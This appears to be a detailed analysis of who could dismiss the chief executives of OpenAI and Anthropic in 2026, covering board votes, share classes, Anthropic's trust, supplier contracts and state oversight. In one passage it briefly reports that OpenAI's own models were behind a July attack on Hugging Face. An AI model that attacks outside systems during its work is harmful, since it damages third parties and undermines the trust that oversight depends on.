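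Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom all sell computing to Anthropic and own part of it. Their shares are mostly Class N, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as non-voting stock held mainly by strategic partners. This keeps them out of board elections but does not affect their contractual rights. Amazon's agreement limits its stake to 12 per cent of the company, but Amazon can waive the limit and already owns more.

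Broadcom has the most roles, since it leases Google-designed chips to Anthropic and will also lend it money for the rent. Anthropic never receives the loan as cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13 per cent interest instead of 9. A default can also limit Anthropic's use of the loan just as the lease payments fall due. Anthropic warned investors of "potential conflicts of interest". More lenders have joined since. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will use their financing to buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic.

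SpaceXAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, develops the rival Grok models. Once the initial terms end in January and March 2027, it will be able to withdraw without claiming that Anthropic did anything wrong. Anthropic expects to be paying it about $3.1 billion a month by then, so few suppliers could do more damage at short notice, although SpaceXAI would lose that income.

OpenAI has made commitments on a similar scale, but much less about them is public. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, which is still a large shareholder. The count is rough because it includes contracts at face value, even where the amounts are only upper limits, and its total for Anthropic, $671.5 billion, is well below the prospectus figure. OpenAI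 has made no public filing, and most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

The suppliers now depend on their customers too. Oracle's entire $300 billion on that list comes from OpenAI, and Anthropic will probably be Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Such suppliers have good reason to want the payments to continue, and less reason to care who is chief executive. By contrast, Microsoft in 2023 was trying to keep particular researchers away from Google. A supplier leasing out computing capacity for ten years might accept any successor who could keep the AI company's customers and pay its bills.

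Keeping customers may be the hard part. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills stay fixed. In the first half of 2026, computing and infrastructure took 55 per cent of its revenue. But Anthropic also expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, and $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from the end of September. At that rate, the new money would cover about 20 months of those commitments even with no revenue. A board with that much cash could let a crisis run for months before a supplier's refusal to lend decided the outcome, whereas OpenAI's board in 2023 had only days.

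### One supplier or many

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips and argues that this diversity makes it more resilient, although Amazon remains its main cloud provider. Having more suppliers should give each one less power over the company. It also means more companies have to be content with any major decision, including removing a founder.

Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing in protest at a founder's dismissal. With five suppliers acting independently, the chance that at least one withdraws is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Whether this cripples the company depends on how many of the five it needs to keep operating.

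| Suppliers | Chance that withdrawals cripple the company |
|---|---|
| One | 20% |
| Five, acting independently, if the company can lose any two | 6% |
| Five, acting independently, if the company cannot lose any | 67% |
| Five that all stay or all withdraw together | 20% |

Having many suppliers helps a board only if the company has spare computing capacity and the suppliers don't all pull back at once. AI companies seldom have much to spare, because they use nearly all the computing they can get. Anthropic's suppliers are also less independent of one another than they appear. Google and Broadcom developed the same family of chips together, and both own Anthropic shares, so a fall in its value would hurt both at once. Still, five suppliers are unlikely to withdraw completely over a change of chief executive, especially if Anthropic has to pay them either way. They are more likely to delay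 new financing or demand tougher terms in the next contract. That would hurt the company, but the board would have time to defend its decision.

No such conflict has become public. Zinner notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

### Clauses that a removal might trigger

A contract can also make a supplier's or lender's rights depend on who runs a company. A key-person clause, common in investment funds, applies when a named individual leaves. A change-of-control clause usually applies when someone acquires most of a company's votes and, in some loan agreements, when new directors replace most of the board. Dismissing a chief executive would not normally trigger a change-of-control clause, but a deal to bring him back might if it required most of the directors to resign, as happened at OpenAI.

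It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's computing contracts contain such clauses. OpenAI's are mostly private. Anthropic has filed several of its financing agreements, but Rijo reports that it blacked out large parts, including chip prices and the revenue targets behind Google's financing. The rule it relied on allows this only for information that is not material to investors. It would be hard to call a right to withdraw billions of dollars if Dario Amodei left immaterial, which is some reason to doubt that the blacked-out passages contain one. Contracts that Anthropic did not file could still contain one. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. The prospectus did not name Akamai, to which Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion.

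Ordinary financial terms can have much the same effect. Google may defer part of its remaining financing if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months falls short of agreed targets. If dismissing the chief executive drove away enough customers, Google could delay that money when Anthropic most needed it, even if the contract had no clause about who runs the company.

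## Who can remove OpenAI's chief executive now

Lenders and suppliers would react only after Altman's dismissal. In 2023 the nonprofit's directors could dismiss him themselves, but that power has moved. Since October 2025 OpenAI has had two boards, one above the other, with mostly the same members.

### From the Foundation to the chief executive

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI revised the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the revised plan, completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. The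 Foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's stake has since fallen to about 22.5 per cent and Microsoft's to about 23 per cent.

The Foundation controls the Group through OpenAI's Class N shares, regardless of the size of its stake. (These shares are unrelated to Anthropic's Class N, which has no votes.) According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), they give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and a power to remove them. The directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. If they refuse to dismiss Altman, the Foundation has to replace enough of them to get a board that will.

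Other shareholders can remove directors too, but only by a two-thirds vote, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains. If votes match current stakes, these shareholders have 77.5 per cent of the votes, enough to overrule the Foundation, but without Microsoft they have only about 54 per cent. Microsoft therefore has a formal say, which it lacked in 2023, in whether shareholders can remove directors for dismissing Altman. But only the Foundation can appoint their replacements.

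### Two boards with nine members in common

In mid-2026 the Foundation's board had eight members, Altman and seven others. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the seven as independent: Bret Taylor, the chair; Adam D'Angelo, the only member besides Altman left from the 2023 board; Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Zico Kolter; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Adebayo Ogunlesi; and Nicole Seligman. Every member except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, where he was a non-voting observer.

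Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the Group in July (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board. The Foundation now has 11 directors and the Group has nine, if Christiano, like Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board.

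Christiano's appointment may not satisfy both states. Delaware wanted at least two Foundation directors to be off the Group's board by late October 2026, and Kolter and Christiano meet that condition. California's agreement requires one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, but Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. Read literally, the agreement means one of the directors at that time should have left the Group's board.

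Altman has a vote on both boards. The published conditions do not bar him from voting on his own job, though a director in his position would normally stand aside. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Under Delaware's default rules, which the bylaws may change, a decision takes five votes on the Group's board and six on the Foundation's if every director attends. If only a bare quorum attends, it takes three votes on the Group's board and four on the Foundation's.

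Because the boards overlap, the Foundation can do little as a separate check. It can overrule the Group's board only when the vote there is close. The table assumes that each director attends and votes the same way on both boards, and that Altman votes for himself.

| Group directors for dismissal (of 9) | Kolter and Christiano | Foundation directors for dismissal (of 11) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
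| 4 | Both for | 6 | The Group's board refuses, but the Foundation can replace it |
| 5 | Both against | 5 | The Group's board dismisses Altman, but the Foundation can reverse it |
| 5 | One for, one against | 6 | The dismissal stands |
| 6 | Both against | 6 | The dismissal stands |

In the second case Altman's own vote would be decisive. Without it, his supporters on the Foundation's board would be tied five to five with his opponents and could not replace anyone. Outsiders don't know whether he would have to recuse himself.

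On paper, the directors can remove the chief executive more easily than their predecessors could. In 2023, the outside directors needed an employee's vote to act. Today Altman is the only employee on either board. Five of the eight other Group directors would have to vote to remove him, so they could do it even if three disagreed.

They may never use those votes. Most of them joined after Altman's return, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as people "who largely defer to Altman". California's agreement requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement, but it lets the Group's board decide who qualifies. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that a majority of the directors have business ties to OpenAI or interests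 in the sector. Vélez and Vince, for example, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers. Those companies don't necessarily favour Altman, but as customers they have a reason to dislike disruption at OpenAI.

The campaigners also point out that if most Foundation directors are loyal to the Group, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the Group's directors mainly strengthens those directors against big shareholders such as Microsoft. The rights that protect the mission from investors can therefore also protect Altman from them. The campaigners cite a *Financial Times* report, published when OpenAI was considering such rights, that companies often use them to entrench founders.

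### What the attorneys general can ask

The Foundation is a Delaware charity with its assets and headquarters in California, so both states supervise it. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, the two states agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for about 20 conditions, but neither approved it outright. They also reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI broke the conditions.

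The conditions most relevant to a dismissal are about safety. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, which can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter can attend all the Group's board meetings and must receive everything its directors regularly receive, plus any extra safety information they are given.

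This partly addresses the old board's complaint that it learned too little from Altman, since someone outside the Group's board now has a right to its papers. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. But the committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the July attack on Hugging Face, and it has not disclosed whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

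The committee can stop a product but cannot dismiss the chief executive. However, if Altman released a model that the committee had ordered him to hold back, the directors would have a specific breach to cite, which they lacked in 2023.

The mission-only rule could also affect how directors weigh a dismissal. If they had lost confidence in Altman over safety, the rule would arguably forbid them to keep him for the sake of the share price. They would balance interests as usual if they distrusted him over a financial matter. Many cases would involve both, as the 2023 dismissal did, and OpenAI has not published how it defines a safety and security question.

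The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control of the Group, a change to its mission, a weakening of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. These do not include dismissing a chief executive. Not For Private Gain, which cites the full Delaware statement, describes Delaware's notice requirement as covering the same matters apart from the headquarters. Delaware's announcement uses the looser phrase "significant changes in corporate governance", which someone could stretch to cover a dismissal. Replacing several directors to bring Altman back, as happened in 2023, would not obviously require notice.

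The attorneys general of California and Delaware could not veto a dismissal, but both could ask for the reasons. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior Group managers must be available every quarter. California law also lets the attorney general demand a charity's records and question its officers to check that it is pursuing its purpose. To reverse a dismissal, either attorney general would have to persuade a court that the Foundation's directors had breached their duties. That would probably be hard, because Delaware judges defer heavily to boards.

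Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle also intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove Group directors who were undermining the mission. The two offices are the nearest thing OpenAI has to an outside body that can examine its directors' reasons and impose a consequence. But they do not have to publish what they learn, so employees and customers might be no better informed.

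### Whether $167 billion makes the Foundation cautious

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to receive more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This makes it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the *New York Times*. In 2023 the nonprofit's stake in the business was reportedly about 2 per cent, plus any profits above the investors' caps.

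The Foundation now has a great deal to lose from a botched dismissal, because nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI. If OpenAI's value fell by a fifth and did not recover, the Foundation would lose about $33 billion, more than the $25 billion it has promised to spend on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

The share rights may add to this effect. They appear to consist of a warrant, a contractual right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Suppose the directors can choose between a careful chief executive who is certain to multiply the price by eight, and a bold one with an even chance of multiplying it by 15 or leaving it unchanged. The average outcome is an eightfold rise either way, so the ordinary shares give no reason to prefer either candidate, but the warrant can pay out only under the bold one. Not For Private Gain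 raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed where the public might need caution. Directors who thought Altman reckless but likely to produce enormous growth would have a financial reason to keep him.

This argument has limits. The Foundation's directors do not own its shares, so they would not lose money themselves. Where safety is at stake, they are supposed to ignore shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's. Losses also matter less to a charity that spends so little of what it has. Even after a 90 per cent fall, its holding would be worth almost $17 billion, about 400 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. Keeping a chief executive whom the directors distrust might also destroy value, though more slowly.

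The holding is probably most dangerous once a dismissal has gone wrong. Directors who backed down in 2023 could say they were saving the company. Today they could also say they were saving billions of dollars for medical research, and many decent people would find that hard to argue with.

### The verdict in Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit offered a way to remove Altman without a directors' vote. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that the suit also sought to end OpenAI's for-profit status. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the advisory jury found on 18 May 2026, after only two hours, that Musk had sued too late.

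The verdict left the restructuring in place, but the jurors answered only questions about timing and did not rule on the accusations, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He would have to overturn the finding that he sued too late, and would then probably need a second trial before a court could order any change to OpenAI. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict does not settle what they could do.

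### Who would take over, and the plan to list the shares

The attorneys general's conditions do not require OpenAI to have a succession plan. The obvious internal successor to Altman is Greg Brockman, who is still president and now also runs the applications business. He knows the company better than any outsider would, but he resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023. If he did so again, the directors would lose two of the company's most senior managers at once. Because Brockman now runs more of the company, the directors would need his cooperation more than they did in 2023, which strengthens Altman's position.

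Other senior jobs have changed hands or been vacant. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, moved to the Foundation to lead its work on AI resilience. *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the top communications job was vacant for ten months until Hazelbaker accepted it in November, after turning it down in the spring. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September. A board that dismissed Altman would need experienced managers to hold the company together, ideally including some who did not owe their jobs to him.

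OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had filed to list its shares, and Altman said in September that the listing would wait until 2027. Until then, the planned listing could have the same effect as Thrive's tender offer in 2023, because employees and investors expect a chance to sell and a sudden dismissal would almost certainly delay it.

After a listing, employees could sell their shares on the open market and would no longer need the board's help to do so. But directors would see the share price react to their decisions within minutes, and Nvidia's reversal in November suggests how hard that pressure can be to withstand.

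The Foundation would keep control after a listing only if it kept its Class N shares. Under California's agreement, only the Foundation's directors can decide whether to give up those shares. New investors might ask them to, and nine of the 11 directors also sit on the board of the company seeking the investment. California would probably get 21 days' notice, because giving up the shares would amount to a change of control. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers.

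### If the directors lost confidence in Altman tomorrow

The restructuring made the early steps of a dismissal safer than in 2023, but it did much less to make the later steps safer, and those were where the board lost that year.

1. The directors would have to compare their concerns and check the evidence. California's agreement requires three committees made up only of independent directors, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. If the committees exist, which OpenAI has not publicly confirmed, one of them could hire lawyers and interview witnesses without Altman in the room. If he found out, he could no longer stop a dismissal by winning over a single director. He would need four of the other eight.

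2. They would then need a valid way to decide. A written consent of the Group's board would require Altman's signature, and a special meeting would require notice to him. At a regular meeting they could raise his dismissal without warning. The Foundation could also remove him from the Group's board first, which would leave the other eight free to sign a consent. But he sits on the Foundation's board too, so the same difficulty arises there, unless the Foundation has kept its old rule that directors acting as members can remove a colleague by majority consent.

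3. Five of the nine Group directors would have to vote for dismissal. With exactly five, the decision could fall to a vote of the Foundation's board within days. A sixth vote, or the support of Kolter or Christiano, would protect it. Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he saw a 15 per cent risk over three years of catastrophic loss of control of AI. He would probably take a safety complaint seriously, but that doesn't tell anyone how he would vote on one about candour.

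4. The directors would have to announce the decision. The attorneys general's conditions add no duty to explain it to the public, so employees would be as free to assume the worst as they were in 2023.

5. Someone would have to run the company that afternoon. If the interim chief executive began working for Altman's return, as Murati did, the directors would again be looking for a replacement in public.

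6. Employees, Microsoft and lenders would then decide whether to cooperate. A mass departure would be harder to arrange than in 2023, but OpenAI still needs outside money, so investors could do serious damage just by waiting. The board has also lost its counter-threat over AGI, because since the restructuring, as Not For Private Gain notes, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude it.

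7. Anyone who wanted Altman back would have to change the minds of enough directors. Shareholders could try to force the issue by removing up to three of them. If all three came from a majority of five, Altman's side would lead by four to two until the Foundation filled the seats. But a shareholder vote takes time, and this one would need Microsoft's support. It would be quicker to press directors to resign or reverse themselves, as employees and investors did at OpenAI in 2023. Six Foundation directors could then put a new board in charge of the Group, and it could reappoint him the same day.

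## Anthropic's trust and its founders' controlling share

Nine people sit on both OpenAI boards that could remove Altman. Anthropic has a single board with seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four directors, and the seven co-founders together elect the other three. A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a co-founder and a director.

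On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who "actually gets to say no" when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. The trust elects four of the seven directors, which formally gives it that power. But Anthropic's employees can sometimes overrule the trust on one of those four seats, leaving it without a majority.

### Five classes of shares

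Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, calls the structure "novel". The structure separates votes from profits by dividing the shares into five classes.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on other shareholder matters, including the other three directors | None |
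| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Full |

Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust's votes and the founders' votes shouldn't be added together, because they vote on different questions. Between them, the trust and the founders choose every director. In the S-1, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

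The founders' votes do not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the November offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake. With ordinary dual-class shares, founders who give shares away lose the votes that come with them. At Anthropic, the 50.1 per cent belongs to the founders' company, Founder LLC, so the founders keep it however few shares they own, and issuing new shares can't dilute it. Before the listing, two people familiar with the plan told The Information (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*) that the extra votes were meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

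Investors used to have their own board seat. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the seat in the same funding round as the trust's share. Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture-capital firm Spark Capital, held it before the listing. She was still a director in late October, but the founders' share now gives them the power to decide who holds the seat.

The founders control these votes only if a majority of those remaining agree on how to vote the Class F share. Otherwise, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, if 60 per cent of Class A votes favour a board candidate, so do 60 per cent of Class F votes, and the candidate wins with 60 per cent overall. On a yes-or-no question, the founders can't deadlock if all seven vote, but they can if one abstains or an even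 number remain.

### The trustees and what they learn

The trust gained its power in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan for the trustees to elect one of five directors at first, then two and finally three. The board has since grown to seven.

The trust had filled four of its five seats by late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris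 Stubbs to the trust*, expected the share offering to put increasing pressure on the trust structure.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Shareholders and founders have no vote. The simplest way for the trustees to remove a colleague is therefore to wait and not re-elect them. OpenAI's old nonprofit board also chose its own members, which protected it from investors but left it with few allies.

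The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, but they influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Under the original design, they also receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards required as models become more capable, also committed the company to sharing its safety decisions about powerful new models with the board and the trust.

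The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and finance chief of Microsoft. The trust elected both. They can ask managers questions that the trustees can't easily ask from outside, but they are part-time directors and learn about the models mostly from the company's staff. Helen Toner complained of the same dependence when she was on OpenAI's board, and the trustees are further from the work than she was because they don't sit on Anthropic's board.

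### The seat that employees can contest

*Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reading of the filing, describes a check on the trust. One of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the trust picks someone for that seat, or removes its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. If the employees side with the board, the trust's decision does not stand.

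Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. She is Anthropic's president, a co-founder, the chair of its board and Dario Amodei's sister. Stock-exchange rules normally require independent directors to choose a company's board candidates, but they exempt a "controlled company", and Anthropic counts as one because of the trust's power over the board. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put her on the committee, so the trust's power over the board allows a founder to help challenge the trust.

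Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. TechCrunch describes a narrower mechanism, which covers one seat and which the committee can use only after the trust has acted. The founders can't call an employee vote to remove a director they dislike, and the employees can't vote to cancel a dismissal.

The trust fully controls three directors and the founders' share controls three, so the one designated director can still decide any question on which the two sides disagree. Anthropic's employees have a legal vote on that seat, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave before anyone took their opinions into account. If the vote is secret, it would also avoid the pressure to sign that made the 2023 letter hard to interpret.

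### What it would take to end the trust

Shareholders may also be able to abolish the trust. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, but did not publish the thresholds. Critics objected that nobody could judge the trust's independence without knowing the thresholds.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an older version of the company's charter, found that changing the trust's powers in the charter required a set level of shareholder support and the votes of at least 75 per cent of the board. On a board of seven that means six directors, so at least three of the trust's four directors would have to agree. In early October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the charter that would let other shareholders override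 the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was not then public.

According to 凤凰网, the trust continues until ordinary shareholders with 85 per cent of the votes decide to end it, or until it chooses to withdraw and the board approves. The summary of voting rights at the front of the S-1 doesn't give this figure, so it rests on TechCrunch's account. TechCrunch mentions it when describing what happens after the founders' control has ended, and doesn't say whether shareholders could end the trust sooner.

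For now the founders could probably stop such a vote either way. If the 85 per cent covers all votes, their 50.1 per cent gives them a veto. If it covers only Class A shares, a rough calculation puts them close to a veto. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund are about 5 per cent of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in total. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of those, and nearly all of their shares are non-voting. That leaves about 11 billion Class A shares, of which the founders' 1.7 billion would be about 15 per cent. Reaching 85 per cent without them would require practically every other Class A shareholder to vote in favour.

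That will change as the founders give their shares away. If they keep a fifth of them, they will have about 3 per cent of the Class A votes, and the other shareholders could then reach 85 per cent without them. That threshold would still be very hard to reach in a widely held company, where many shareholders never vote.

If the trust disappeared, the directors would still have to consider the mission. KSL reports that even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the Class T share, the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the Delaware rulings and statute show that courts give directors great freedom to balance that benefit against profit.

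### If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei

The trust can't dismiss a chief executive. The directors it chooses would have to do it, and they owe their duties to the company, so they don't have to follow the trustees' wishes. The table counts the votes under Delaware's default rules. It assumes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi vote against Dario's dismissal, except where noted.

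| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, and the trust's four directors agree | 4 | 3 | He is out |
| All seats filled, and the designated director backs him | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| One trust seat vacant | 3 | 3 | He stays, because a tied motion fails |
| One trust seat vacant, and he leaves the room | 3 | 2 | He is out |
| One trust seat vacant, and Razavi votes for dismissal | 4 | 2 | He is out |

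If the trustees wanted to remove Amodei and their own four directors refused, the trustees could replace three of them without anyone's approval. They could replace the fourth without cause only if the nominating committee or the employees agreed. If neither did, the three new directors would face four votes for Amodei. The founders and employees together could therefore keep a chief executive whom every trustee wanted to remove, as long as the designated director also supported him.

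Jay Kreps left a vacancy on the board in May 2026, about five weeks after the trust appointed Narasimhan to its fourth seat, and the board still had only six members in late October. The trust's three directors were then Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. During those months the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but had not done so.

A vacancy also makes it easier to avoid a vote. A quorum is four of the seven seats, so if the three founder-elected directors stayed away, the trust's three could not hold a valid meeting. If all six attended and Amodei abstained, three votes would not be a majority of those present. The trust's directors would need him, his sister or Razavi to cooperate, or at least to follow the usual practice of leaving the room when a director has a personal interest. The trust could fill the vacant seat first. But if that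 seat is the designated one, the nominating committee could send its choice to the employees, and the board would have plenty of warning.

Before the listing, according to loops, the charter let the chief executive break a tie on the board. The new charter may have dropped this power, since later descriptions of the structure do not mention it. If it remains, it would do little to protect Amodei from dismissal, because a tied motion fails anyway. It would help him pass motions he supported, since on a board of six he would need only two allies.

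The power would also come with the job of chief executive, so Amodei would lose it if he were removed, and his successor would gain it. Suppose the trust's directors removed him with Razavi's help and appointed an interim chief executive, and Razavi then changed her mind. A vote to bring him back would tie at three to three. An interim chief executive who had come to regret the dismissal, as Mira Murati did at OpenAI, could break the tie in his favour.

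### If the founders tried to bring him back

OpenAI's directors could remove Altman from both his job and the board. The trust's directors could not remove Amodei from the board, because his seat depends on the founders' share. If they dismissed him from his job, he would probably stay on the board as a critic of his successor. He could vote on his own return, and he could block any decision the board tried to make by written consent by refusing to sign.

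The founders would need four of their seven votes to use the Class F share to support him. They could then keep him on the board and replace Razavi if she had voted against him. They could also block a merger or charter change that his successor wanted. But they could fill only three seats. If the trust's four directors all opposed reinstating him, the motion would lose four to three, however many public shareholders supported him.

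The founders would therefore have to win over one of the trust's directors or persuade the trustees to appoint someone more sympathetic. Blocking the trust's candidate for the designated seat would leave the seat empty and give the founders a tie at best. Legally, the trust is in a stronger position against the founders than OpenAI's directors were against their staff.

But OpenAI's outside directors still held a majority of their board when they gave in. Anthropic's founders include its president, Daniela Amodei, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. If they threatened to leave with much of the research staff, the trust's directors would face the same choice as OpenAI's did, in a company with far more customers and hundreds of billions of dollars of computing commitments. The share price would fall while they were deciding. The trustees could not easily hold their directors to a decision,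 because a wavering director in the designated seat would be slow to replace.

The founders might disagree, though. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever voted to remove a fellow co-founder at OpenAI. If three of Anthropic's founders supported the dismissal, three opposed it and one abstained, the Class F votes would follow the public's. Shareholders would then decide who held the other three seats, and they might well want the chief executive back.

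### If most of the founders left

The Class F share disappears if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. Four founders can therefore leave without ending the founders' control. Because decisions require a majority of the remaining founders, the number who must agree would then fall from four to two. Those two could direct 50.1 per cent of the votes and choose three directors.

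If a fifth founder left and nobody rejoined within 90 days, the founders' share would lapse, and Class A shareholders would elect the three directors the trust doesn't elect. The founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

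Public shareholders would gain less influence than one might expect from electing three directors. KSL reports that the board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. Most large American companies now elect all their directors every year. Under Delaware's default rules, shareholders can remove directors from a board divided this way only for cause. A majority of shareholders might therefore need three annual meetings to replace all three of their directors, and the trust's four directors would still outvote the replacements.

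These rules give the founders a reason to hesitate before resigning in protest at a dismissal. If leaving the company also meant leaving Founder LLC, they would lose their legal control three months after five of them resigned. They would have the most influence while threatening to leave and in the first weeks after leaving, when the Class F share still carried voting rights and the directors could still persuade them to return.

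### Who would have to give reasons

No known rule requires the trust or the board to explain publicly why it removed a chief executive. The trust does not have to make public filings about itself, as loops notes. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to report the dismissal but not the reason.

The same would be true if the trust replaced a director without cause in order to get the votes for a dismissal. But a director who lost the argument over Amodei could make part of it public by resigning, because a listed company must describe a disagreement that leads a director to resign.

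An employee vote might produce a fuller explanation. To win one, the trust would have to tell the staff why it wanted to appoint or remove the designated director, and the founders would have to answer. The staff could examine those reasons and act on them by voting, which is the closest Anthropic's design comes to accountability. But they would vote only if that one seat was at issue and the nominating committee had objected. If all four of the trust's directors agreed to dismiss Amodei, the employees would have no vote and might be told as little as OpenAI's staff were.

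### Too weak or too strong

Critics disagree about whether the trust has too little power or too much. Those who think it has too little first argued that, before the listing, Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked, and that the agreement that might have settled the question was private. The filing partly resolved this objection by showing that the trust has clear power over three seats and that the founders' 50.1 per cent does not extend to them. But these critics now have a better argument, because the trust can lose its majority through the contested fourth seat.

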